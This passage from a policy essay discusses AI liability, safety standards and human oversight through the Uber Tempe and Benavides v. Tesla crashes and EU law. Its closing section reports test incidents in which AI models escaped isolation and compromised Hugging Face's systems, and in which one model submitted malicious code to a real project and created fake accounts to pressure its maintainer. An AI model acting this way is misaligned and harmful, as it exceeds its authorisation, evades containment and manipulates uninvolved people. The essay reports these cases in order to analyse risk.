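| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Continued |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | Continued |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle, then by turns a vehicle and an unknown object | Continued |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not in the car's path | Continued |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's path | Planned to steer around her |
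| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Held back emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it had no basis for predicting that she would keep crossing. The car still had enough room to stop 3.9 seconds before impact. It was about 74 metres away and, under the software's braking limits, would have needed a little over 40 metres. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told the NTSB its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

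Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert the operator during that second. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard to make it less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them.

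The design therefore depended on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. Video from inside the car shows her looking down until about a second before the impact. According to her phone records, she was streaming a television show, but her lawyers said she was reading work messages on another phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

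It also found that Uber had done little to keep operators attentive. The company filmed them but rarely checked the recordings. Less than five months before the crash, it had gone from two operators per car to one. The unit running the tests had no standalone safety division and no formal safety plan, according to Fortune.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

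Only Vasquez faced criminal punishment. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, but in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Her lawyer told the court that such a crash was inevitable with only one person in the car. Polk (2019), a prosecutor from another county, took over the decision about Uber because the local office had previously worked with the company. Eight months before the NTSB finished its report, she found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme, according to another Fortune article (2019). Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the company was liable to the family.

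Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description of a crumple zone. She had one main task and the means to do it, so it is hard to call her blameless. But the NTSB called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means Uber could have foreseen it. The punishment fits Elish's description better, because it fell on the person with the least say over the design.

The NTSB's investigation was an account only in the fourth sense. By law, the board does not assign blame, and nobody may use its report as evidence in a civil claim for damages. These rules probably make it easier for companies to speak openly to investigators, but they also mean a family that sues must assemble its own evidence.

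### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

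McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who then took Tesla to trial. They argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and done more to make sure they paid attention. They also criticised the name "Autopilot". Tesla replied that McGee was entirely at fault because both the law and the owner's manual required him to stay in control. He had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode some of the car's safety features.

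In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette Law School Faculty Blog's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains. It put the total loss at $129 million, so Tesla's share was:

0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million

The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million to compensate the victims and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company for especially bad conduct. The total was about $243 million. In effect, the jury decided separately how much Tesla should pay for the harm and how much to punish it for its part in causing it.

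In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and the appeal was still pending in August, according to a case page from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla.

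Part of the appeal is about how to calculate the limit on punitive damages, which Florida generally sets at three times the compensatory damages. Bloom applied the limit to the full loss of $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. Tesla's supporters apply it to Tesla's share of the loss, which would allow only $127.71 million.

The larger dispute is over how far compliance should protect a manufacturer. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), from the Chamber and three other business groups, argues that the car met every industry standard of 2019 and that this alone should rule out punitive damages. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash, partly because the system complied with industry and regulatory standards. It also argues that no car on sale in 2019 would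 have prevented McGee's crash. The groups are Tesla's allies, but *Banner* is a serious precedent for their position.

The result also depended on who was hurt. In most fatal Autopilot crashes, the victim was the driver. According to the Marquette Law School Faculty Blog, a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing from Tesla in most American states. A standard based only on what the user agreed to would leave out people like Benavides and Angulo, who had agreed to nothing.

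### What can an injured person prove?

The plaintiffs nearly went to trial without their best evidence. Moments after the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" showing what its cameras had detected, then marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it didn't have the data. In October 2024, a hacker working for the plaintiffs found the snapshot within minutes on a copy of the car's computer, along with proof that Tesla had received it (Thadani and Siddiqui, *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*).

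The snapshot showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, yet planned a path straight through them. The plaintiffs used this to argue that the car should have warned McGee, and Tesla used it to argue that he would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in less than two seconds. Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but ordered the company to repay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data.

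An injured person shouldn't need a hacker to get evidence. Standards can require companies to create and keep several kinds of records, each of which helps prove something different.

| Record | Where the requirement appears | What it could help to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Named roles | EN 18286, on quality management | Who had the authority to fix a known problem |
| Logs | prEN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC 24970 | What the system did, and in what order |
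| Incident reports | EN 18286 | That the company already knew of similar harm |
| Complaints | EN 18286 | When somebody warned the company |

EN 18286 has a clause on roles, responsibility and authorities. Its value to an injured person depends on whether it identifies who made each decision. The best version would have a senior manager sign each decision to accept a residual risk and give reasons. If Uber had kept such a record, investigators could have seen who approved the removal of the second operator and what that person knew. The person who signs must also have the power to refuse. Otherwise, a company could name a junior employee with no budget and no power to stop a launch as the "responsible person", and that employee would take the blame for decisions they could not prevent.

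The October 2025 draft of CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) defines complaints broadly. A complaint can claim either that a system breaks the rules or that it "has caused or is causing harm". A claimant can therefore complain that the fraud detector caused her to lose her flat, even if she doesn't know which article of the AI Act it broke. Her complaint will make it harder for the provider to argue later that it didn't know about the problem, but it proves only that she warned the provider.

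The same draft defines a serious incident to include harm that a system causes indirectly, which matters when a person makes the final decision. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must generally report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or within 10 if someone died. Until they have informed the authorities, they must not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. But the reports go to the authorities, so an injured person may still need a court order to see them.

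Logs come closest to showing what happened. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft of the international logging standard ISO/IEC 24970, lists the events that should trigger an entry, including software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, signs of bias and interventions by human overseers. It also sets requirements for third-party access. The draft acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, addresses this with a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. The two drafts are meant to work together, with the international one supplying the technical detail and the European one the link to the AI Act. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) noted that neither was final in June 2026.

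How long a company keeps its logs matters as much as what they contain. The AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but the plaintiffs in Florida recovered their data five and a half years after the crash. The European draft's rule on irreversible harm would help in a case like theirs, because it requires providers to keep logs until people can identify and attribute the harm. However, longer storage exposes more of people's private lives. A simple addition would be to require companies to preserve all relevant logs as soon as they learn of a serious injury.

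A court needs more than logs, even perfect ones, to decide who was to blame. The record from Tempe is accurate to a tenth of a second and shows that the software delayed braking. To judge whether the delay was reasonable, a court would also need the engineers' reasons for it and any tests of how it would affect pedestrians.

### What compliance does in a European court

The presumption of conformity protects a company when authorities check whether it has obeyed the AI Act. People who sue over an injury rely on other laws. The most important is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive.

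Liability under the Directive is strict. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the relevant safety requirements and how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

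Suppose a robot lawnmower that went on sale in 2027 cuts a child's foot, and the maker insists that the camera worked normally. The parents can't inspect the software. But if they present enough facts to make their claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as the logs. The court must presume that the mower was defective in any of these situations:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
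- The parents show that the mower broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- The parents show that an obvious malfunction caused the injury during normal use.

If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the parents need only show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the injury. The maker can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

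The maker also has several defences, but following a voluntary standard isn't one of them. It can escape liability if the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement, but the law doesn't require anyone to follow a harmonised standard. It can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. It can also argue that the defect probably did not exist when the mower went on sale, unless the defect came from a software update under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

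Breaking a safety requirement can create a presumption that the product was defective, while meeting every requirement is only evidence that it was not. That evidence may still persuade a judge with no technical training, who may hesitate to call a product defective when it met a detailed standard that the Commission had checked and cited.

The Directive would also change the result for bystanders like Benavides and Angulo. If a defect and another person's carelessness together cause an injury, the manufacturer cannot use the other person's share to reduce what it owes the victim. On the same facts, a manufacturer whose car was defective would owe the whole loss rather than 33% of it, and would then have to try to recover part of it from the driver. It would not owe punitive damages under the Directive.

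The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so an applicant whom a hiring program wrongly rejects cannot use it. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that could have helped her. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The applicant must now rely mainly on discrimination law, under which she has to find and present facts that suggest discrimination before the employer has to disprove it.

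### Should following a standard be a defence?

American courts have long been reluctant to let an industry set its own duty of care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed the weather forecast and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held these owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Courts today generally treat compliance with a standard as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may find that evidence insufficient.

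Some American legislators want to give compliance with a standard more weight. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, gave a defence to companies that found and corrected a violation themselves and otherwise followed a recognised framework, such as ISO/IEC 42001. That defence applied only to enforcement by the state's attorney general. In 2025, an early version of a Californian bill, SB 813, went further and would have given developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage if a private body approved by the state had certified their AI. Ohio has offered a similar defence since 2018 to companies that suffer data breaches despite following a recognised cybersecurity standard.

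These "safe harbours" have advantages. Following a standard costs money, and the prospect of legal protection gives companies a reason to spend it. Small companies in particular would know what they had to do. Without protection, careful records can even become a liability, since a company that documents a risk creates evidence for anyone who later sues. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce adds in its brief that juries judge old products with hindsight, and that Tesla might have reduced its legal exposure by leaving out driver assistance. If companies did that, more people could die, but the brief doesn't name a company that has withdrawn a safety feature for this reason.

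If meeting the standard is a full defence against claims, a company has no financial reason to do better than the standard. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's lawnmowers meet the standard and seriously injure one person every two years, at an average of €200,000 in compensation, or €100,000 a year. A better sensor would cost €60,000 a year for the whole fleet and prevent four in five of these injuries. If the company has to pay for injuries, the sensor saves it €80,000 a year in compensation, which is more than the sensor costs. If compliance protects the company from every claim, the sensor saves it nothing, and the injured people bear the cost of their injuries.

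How much harm a safe harbour does depends on the standard behind it. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on a product's errors, so a well-managed company could earn protection for a dangerous product. The European draft on risk management lets each provider choose its own criteria for acceptable risk. If following it were a complete defence, a provider could avoid liability by meeting criteria it had set itself.

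A better rule would let compliance reduce a company's blame but not the compensation it owes. A company that had honestly followed a demanding standard would be protected from punitive damages and perhaps from fines, but an injured person could still recover her losses if the product was defective. The company could insure against those claims and include the premium in its prices, so that the people who benefit from the product would help pay for the harm it does. The company should lose its protection if its own logs, complaints or incident reports had revealed a danger that the standard missed and it kept selling the product unchanged.

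## Where do ethical and technical safety requirements conflict?

In a safety calculation, engineers express a requirement such as "a person must be able to take over" as a number, usually an estimate of how many of the machine's failures that person will catch. This estimate affects how reliable the machine has to be, so an engineer who assumes that people are good at oversight can justify a less reliable machine. The people who watch it then take on more of the risk and often the blame.

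### How oversight becomes a number

Suppose a machine fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours of use, and its operator catches 90% of the failures in time. One failure in ten gets through, or one in 10,000 hours. If the operator catches only 50%, one gets through every 2,000 hours. As a formula,

Uncaught failures per hour = *r* × (1 − *h*),

where *r* is the machine's failure rate per hour and *h* is the share of failures the operator catches. The formula also shows how good the machine must be to meet a fixed target.

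| Share the operator catches | Uncaught failures, if the machine fails once in 1,000 hours | Machine needed for one uncaught failure in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | One in 10,000 hours | One failure in 1,000 hours |
| 50% | One in 2,000 hours | One failure in 5,000 hours |
| None | One in 1,000 hours | One failure in 10,000 hours |

A provider that claims operators catch 90% of failures is allowed to sell a machine that fails ten times as often as one that nobody watches. If operators catch only 50%, five times as many failures get through as the provider calculated, and the operator on duty may be blamed, as the safety driver was after the crash in Tempe.

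*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018) explains how ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on faults in electrical and electronic systems, rates risk in classes instead of percentages. Engineers rate how badly a fault could injure someone (severity), how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous (exposure), and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm (controllability). A table converts these ratings into an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous engineering. If severity and exposure are at their highest, a fault that is difficult to control gets level D, but one that at least 99% of drivers could normally control gets level B. The standard's target for dangerous random hardware faults is ten times stricter at D than at B.

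Brewer and colleagues applied the method to software that steers a car to keep it in its lane. If the software switches off unexpectedly, they rate the hazard level B when the driver is paying attention and level D when the driver isn't. They had good reason to doubt that drivers would pay attention. In simulator studies, drivers who had used automation for less than an hour took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake, during which a car at 110 km/h travels another 24 to 46 metres. Other studies suggest that a distracted driver may need about ten seconds to focus on the road again.

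The assumption about the driver also determines what counts as a safe state. If the driver is attentive, the software can hand back the steering. If not, the car has to keep steering until the driver is ready, or slow down and stop, and it may need duplicate components to do so. An attentive driver can therefore take the place of a backup component, but can't make up for every fault. If the software steers too hard and takes the car out of its lane, the hazard gets level D even with an attentive driver.

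The "people involved" in a controllability rating include pedestrians and others near the car. A manufacturer could therefore cite a pedestrian's ability to jump aside to justify a lower integrity level. The lower level may reflect the physical risk correctly, but it gives the pedestrian a safety task she never agreed to.

Chemical plants give operators credit in a similar way. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a plant may count an alarm and the operator's response to it as reducing a risk by a factor of up to ten. If the plant claims more, it must treat them as a safety instrumented system, which must meet a more demanding standard. According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some companies allowed no credit for alarms, while others allowed a factor of 100.

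Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, reports that companies tended to be optimistic in their claims about human reliability and rarely analysed the operator's task. They often considered whether the operator would notice the hazard, but not whether the operator would then do the right thing. HSE would not accept an operator as a separate layer of protection if the alarm depended on the same sensor as the ordinary control system, because one broken sensor could make both fail.

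Independence matters just as much when an AI system checks a person's work. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who identifies 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that identifies 70%. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the hazards. If the assistant misses every hazard the researcher misses, they both miss 20%, the same as the researcher working alone. A standard that gives credit for a second check should therefore require evidence of how often both checks fail on the same case.

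### Fix the machine first

Engineers choose protective measures in a set order called the hierarchy of risk control. They first make the design safer, then add protective devices, and rely on warnings and training only for the risks that remain. The maker of a robot lawnmower should move the blade further under the housing before it prints a warning, because the housing also protects a child who can't read. Article 9 of the AI Act follows this order, and CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management has a clause on how to apply it.

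Most human oversight belongs on the lower steps. A stop button is a protective device, but it works only if somebody presses it in time. An instruction to "monitor the results carefully" is only information. If a hiring program marks down applicants with career breaks, its provider should therefore try to correct the program before asking recruiters to watch for the problem. Gaube and colleagues likewise treat oversight as one layer of risk management and warn that it can't address every risk.

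The British fuel industry moved up the hierarchy after a storage tank at the Buncefield depot overflowed in 2005 and caused a huge explosion. According to Chambers, the industry had relied on operators both to control tank filling and to reduce its risks. Operators kept both tasks afterwards, but the industry added an electromechanical device as the last layer of protection.

The order does not rank measures by how well they work. A design change might remove 10% of a program's errors, while a well-run review catches 60% of the rest. A provider should do both if it can, and measure the effect of each. A standard could also require the provider to state the risk twice, once using the overseer's measured performance and once assuming that the overseer catches nothing. If the second figure is much higher, safety depends heavily on one person's attention, and an assessor could ask why the provider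 hadn't improved the design instead.

### Functional safety when the software has learnt its rules

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, including when something fails. Engineers usually establish it by writing down what the system must do and checking the software against that specification. This is difficult with machine learning because nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like.

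SC 42 first dealt with the problem in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The report lists the missing specification as one of several obstacles, along with limited test coverage, unpredictable behaviour, and changes in a system or its surroundings over time. It also discusses remedies, including redundancy and a supervision function that keeps the AI within safe limits. For example, an AI program could plan a robot arm's movements while a conventional scanner cuts the power whenever somebody comes within a metre. The safety calculation can then depend mainly on the scanner, which engineers know how to test.

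TR 5469 sets no requirements, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set them. According to BSI, it covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI tools that engineers use to develop safety functions. It also addresses how security threats can affect safety. Part 3, which contains examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In 2024, ISO published a separate specification for road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, which explains how to apply ISO 26262 to AI.

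Technical safety standards are better suited to preventing physical injury than interference with rights. A scanner can detect a hand near a robot, but no simple device can detect that a job applicant was rejected unfairly. Providers of hiring programs therefore can't use this kind of detection, the most reliable technique in functional safety, and have to depend more on testing, oversight and records.

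### Who may override an automatic stop?

The AI Act requires that people be able to override a high-risk system and to stop it in a safe state. These two requirements conflict when the system has stopped itself and a person wants to restart it.

On 2 June 2015, engineers at Alton Towers, an English theme park, overrode the control system of a rollercoaster called the Smiler. They had added a fifth train that day, and an empty test train had rolled back and become stuck in a dip in the track. The control system stopped a train full of passengers before it could enter the same section, according to Stafford Crown Court's sentencing remarks (2016). The engineers thought the stop had a different cause and overrode it. The collision injured 16 people, two of whom lost a leg. The Health and Safety Executive found no fault in the control system, according to WiredGov's *Alton Towers’ owners fined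 £5million over Smiler crash* (2016). The company first blamed "human error", but the judge rejected this and found that the engineers had been doing their best within a flawed system, according to The Independent's *Alton Towers Smiler sentencing*.

Automatic systems can be wrong too. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight control software repeatedly pushed their noses down because of false readings from a single sensor on each plane. The pilots tried to counteract the software but could not regain control. Boeing later changed it to compare two sensors and limited how hard it could push the nose down, so that pilots could always overcome it.

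Engineers can remove most of this conflict by setting different rules for stopping and restarting. One person should be able to stop a rollercoaster at once, but restarting it after an automatic stop should require a check that the cause has gone, such as counting the trains. The check is worthwhile even if false alarms are common. If 99 out of 100 stops were false alarms, restarting without checking would avoid 99 short delays but lead to one collision. The conflict is harder to avoid in an aircraft because it can't stop in mid-air. Someone has to decide in advance whether the pilot or the software has the final say when they disagree, and either may be wrong.

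The final European standard on oversight should therefore specify when a person may cancel a system's transition to a safe state.

### Logs and privacy

The people injured by a Tesla in Florida needed the car's recording of the crash to make their case. But a car that records its surroundings also records people who have done nothing wrong. In April 2023, Reuters reported that Tesla employees had shared videos and images recorded by customers' cars on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. One former employee described a video of a naked man approaching his car.

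Logs that a company keeps for one purpose can be used as evidence in a lawsuit. In May 2025, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because newspapers suing the company for copyright infringement wanted evidence. OpenAI had to keep preserving new conversations until late September. No security measure would have prevented this, because the company was obeying a court order.

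For sudden accidents, engineers can avoid much of the conflict. The event data recorders in American cars continuously overwrite their measurements and save the last few seconds only when a crash or similar event occurs. They record speed and braking rather than video. A robotaxi could similarly overwrite its camera images and save them only after a collision, a hard stop or a complaint from a pedestrian.

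This doesn't work for harm that emerges slowly. An applicant may suspect discrimination only a year after her rejection, when a researcher publishes figures on the program that rejected her, and nobody could have known when she was rejected which records would matter. Encryption, strict access rules and replacing names with codes reduce the privacy risk, but somebody must still be able to reconstruct her case from the logs. Deciding how long to keep them therefore means weighing privacy against the ability to investigate. A provider could at least separate the information that explains a score from the rest of the application, and keep only that information for longer.

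### Testing for bias without the sensitive data

A provider can't compare how its program treats ethnic groups without some information about people's ethnicity. EU data protection law generally prohibits using such data, along with data on health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. In *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, van Bekkum (2024) treats the problem as a conflict between non-discrimination law and data protection law. The conflict is less severe for sex and age because they are not specially protected data.

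A standard that requires precise evidence of bias against small minorities also requires providers to collect a lot of sensitive data. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 20% of the qualified applicants in each of two groups, and the provider wants to measure the gap between them with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. It needs about 490 qualified applicants from each group. If one group makes up 5% of qualified applicants, the provider has to ask nearly 10,000 people about their ethnicity to find that many. Halving the margin of error would quadruple the number of people it has to ask.

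The AI Act originally gave only providers of high-risk systems an exception for testing. The July 2026 amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also extended this legal basis, as IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* explains. The new rule, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They may use sensitive data only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and must meet these conditions:

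- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- Technical measures limit the reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first.
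- Its records explain why the data was strictly necessary.

The rule permits the newly covered organisations to test but does not require them to. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the rest of data protection law still applies. Pingen reports in *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* that the EU's data protection authorities regarded the extension as a central concern when the Commission proposed it. Their concern is understandable, because more organisations may now hold data that could itself be used to discriminate. But an employer can't correct ethnic bias that it can't measure, and missing data made many of the published audits in New York unreliable.

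Airbnb reduced the conflict by measuring a racial gap in bookings without keeping a list of its customers' races. In a project that began in 2020, the company sent photos and first names to an outside partner, which recorded the race that people would perceive. Airbnb then analysed the results in a form designed to prevent anyone from linking them to individuals. It reported that in 2021, American guests perceived as Black succeeded in booking 91.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for those perceived as white.

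The EU's new rule would make this method hard to use because it allows no other party to access the data. This condition protects people against careless sharing, but it may also exclude a trusted intermediary that would protect them better than the employer could. The provider must also delete the data, so if it updates its program a year later, it will have to collect the data again to find out whether the bias has returned. Legislators could ease both problems by allowing an independent body to hold the data and run the tests, although such a body would be a target for hackers.

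### Openness and security

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to link records from different authorities and flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. The government kept the risk model secret, partly because people who knew the indicators could change their behaviour to avoid detection. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The system was not transparent enough for anyone to check, and the court saw a risk that it discriminated against people in poor neighbourhoods.

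The government's worry was not baseless, since explanations can reveal a great deal about a program. Suppose a fraud score is a weighted sum of 50 facts about a claimant:

Score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅₀*x*₅₀

Someone who saw only the scores would need about 50 well-chosen test cases to work out all the weights. If the system explained each score by showing how much it would change if each fact changed, a single case would reveal every weight. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli et al., 2019) showed that such explanations also make simple neural networks much easier to copy.

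A claimant who wants to challenge a decision needs to know the reason for it, but rarely needs the model's weights. If she knows that the agency suspended her payments because her income varied, she can show that it varied because she picks fruit in summer. An inspector or a court-appointed expert can examine the full model in confidence. The agency can also check some claims at random, which works even if everyone knows about the checks.

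The remaining trade-off is real but narrow, because secrecy helps only with indicators that dishonest people could easily change if they knew about them, such as the time of day they file a claim. An indicator such as undeclared wages is just as useful after publication, because the only way to avoid it is to declare the wages. A standard could therefore make openness the default and require the provider to justify each item it withholds and name an outside body that may see it.

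### Equal performance and average accuracy

If a developer has already found the most accurate possible model for a given set of data, requiring equal performance across groups can't raise average accuracy and may lower it, because the requirement only rules out some models. But real products are seldom the best possible, and a developer can collect better data or use a better sensor.

Developers can sometimes make a system more accurate for a group they had neglected without making it less accurate for others. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photo, and found that Microsoft's was wrong for 20.8% of women with darker skin. A later test by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that this figure had fallen to 1.5% and that the program's overall error rate had also fallen.

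Improving accuracy for the worst-served group sometimes lowers average accuracy, though the loss can be small. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks* (2020), Shiori Sagawa and colleagues trained programs to recognise blond hair in photos of celebrities. Ordinary training produced an average accuracy of about 95%, but only 41% for blond men, who were rare in the data. A method that concentrated on the worst-served group raised accuracy for blond men to 87% and lowered the average to 93.5%. Most people would probably accept that trade-off for a safety function, though someone in a well-served group could fairly ask whether more photos of blond men would have avoided it.

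Making a system robust can also widen gaps in performance between groups. Han Xu and colleagues (2021) studied image classifiers trained to withstand small changes that an attacker makes to a picture. Under attack, one classifier still recognised 67% of cars but only 17% of cats. A pedestrian detector could develop a similar gap between adults and children, so testers should measure robustness separately for each group, as they should with accuracy. A provider that reports a trade-off should also have to show that it tried better data or sensors, the remedies most likely to remove it.

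### Ways to settle the remaining conflicts

Under Article 9 of the AI Act, providers must balance the Act's requirements, but the Act doesn't rank them. The provider of a hiring program therefore has to decide for itself whether to keep the program's logs for six months, the legal minimum, or for several years in case an applicant sues.

Fixed priorities settle conflicts quickly, so they work best when a machine must act within seconds, as when a robot stops for a person regardless of the production schedule. They suit slower decisions badly because they allow a trivial gain in one value to outweigh a large loss in another. If privacy always came first, the provider would delete the logs after six months, and the applicant who learnt of the discrimination after a year would have no evidence. The provider would have to keep everything indefinitely under a rule that always favoured evidence.

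Another approach sets a minimum for each value before allowing any trade-off. For the hiring program, a standard could require that an applicant be able to reconstruct her case for two years and that nobody at the employer be able to browse old applications. The provider could then choose the cheapest or most accurate design that meets both minimums. This protects people from a provider that would justify seriously harming them by pointing to a benefit to somebody else. It also exposes cases where no design meets every minimum, and the provider must then redesign the product or keep it off the market. Setting the minimums is difficult because the committee must make ethical choices that it would often prefer to leave to companies.

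Documented justification is more flexible. The provider explains what it gained, what it gave up and which alternatives it rejected. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests that could make this reasoning more rigorous, based on precaution, proportionality and keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It also suggests how to adjust measures such as transparency and oversight to the severity and uncertainty of the risk. A provider can still write a convincing justification for a bad decision.

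IEEE 7000, a standard the engineering association IEEE published in 2021, describes how to turn values into technical requirements. A project team first works out how people will use the system and whom it will affect. With some of those people, the team then asks what benefits and harms the system could cause, how it might affect people's character, and which duties are at stake. The team groups the answers into values, ranks the values with senior management's approval, and turns them into requirements. In the hiring example, the team could turn the value of a fair hearing into a requirement that applicants can challenge a rejection for two years, and then into a technical requirement to store each score and its inputs, encrypted, for that time. If an engineer later proposes deleting the logs after six months to save money, the team can see from the record which value the change would affect.

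Kathrin Bednar and Sarah Spiekermann, of Vienna University of Economics and Business, found that people who examined planned products through the three ethical perspectives identified a broad range of values and possible harms, including some that ordinary product planning tends to miss. This evidence is useful, but Spiekermann helped lead the development of IEEE 7000, and the studies measured people's ideas rather than the safety of finished products. Following the process also doesn't guarantee a good ranking of values, since a company could consult applicants, record that they value a fair hearing, and still put its storage costs first.

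A safety standard could combine these approaches by setting minimums and requiring providers to trace and justify any trade-offs they make above them. The provider of the hiring program could then keep two years of logs or five, and would have to explain its choice, but it could not keep only six months.

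## Do the same questions arise for the most capable AI models?

The developers of the models behind ChatGPT and Claude face the same ethical questions as the maker of a lawnmower or a fraud detector, including how much risk to accept and whom to expose to it, but they have much less evidence to go on. A hiring program is used for one task, and its provider can study the people it assesses. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude, by contrast, can be used to write a birthday card, rank job applicants or search software for security flaws.

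A risk assessment usually starts from the product's intended purpose. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so its developer must consider everything the model can do, including in products that other companies build on it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent is built on another company's model, the law regulates both the model and the agent. The duties for the agent depend on its use. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that drafts sales emails usually isn't, even if both run on the same model.

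The harm can also be far worse and harder to undo. A company can recall a faulty lawnmower, but it can't recall a pathogen that somebody released with a model's help, or a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Since the worst of these harms have never happened, developers have no observed failure rate to start from.

The people at risk may have no connection with the product. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how, during internal security tests with reduced safeguards, the company's models escaped their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's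 maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted, but the maintainer had not agreed to take part in a test.

### The EU's Code of Practice

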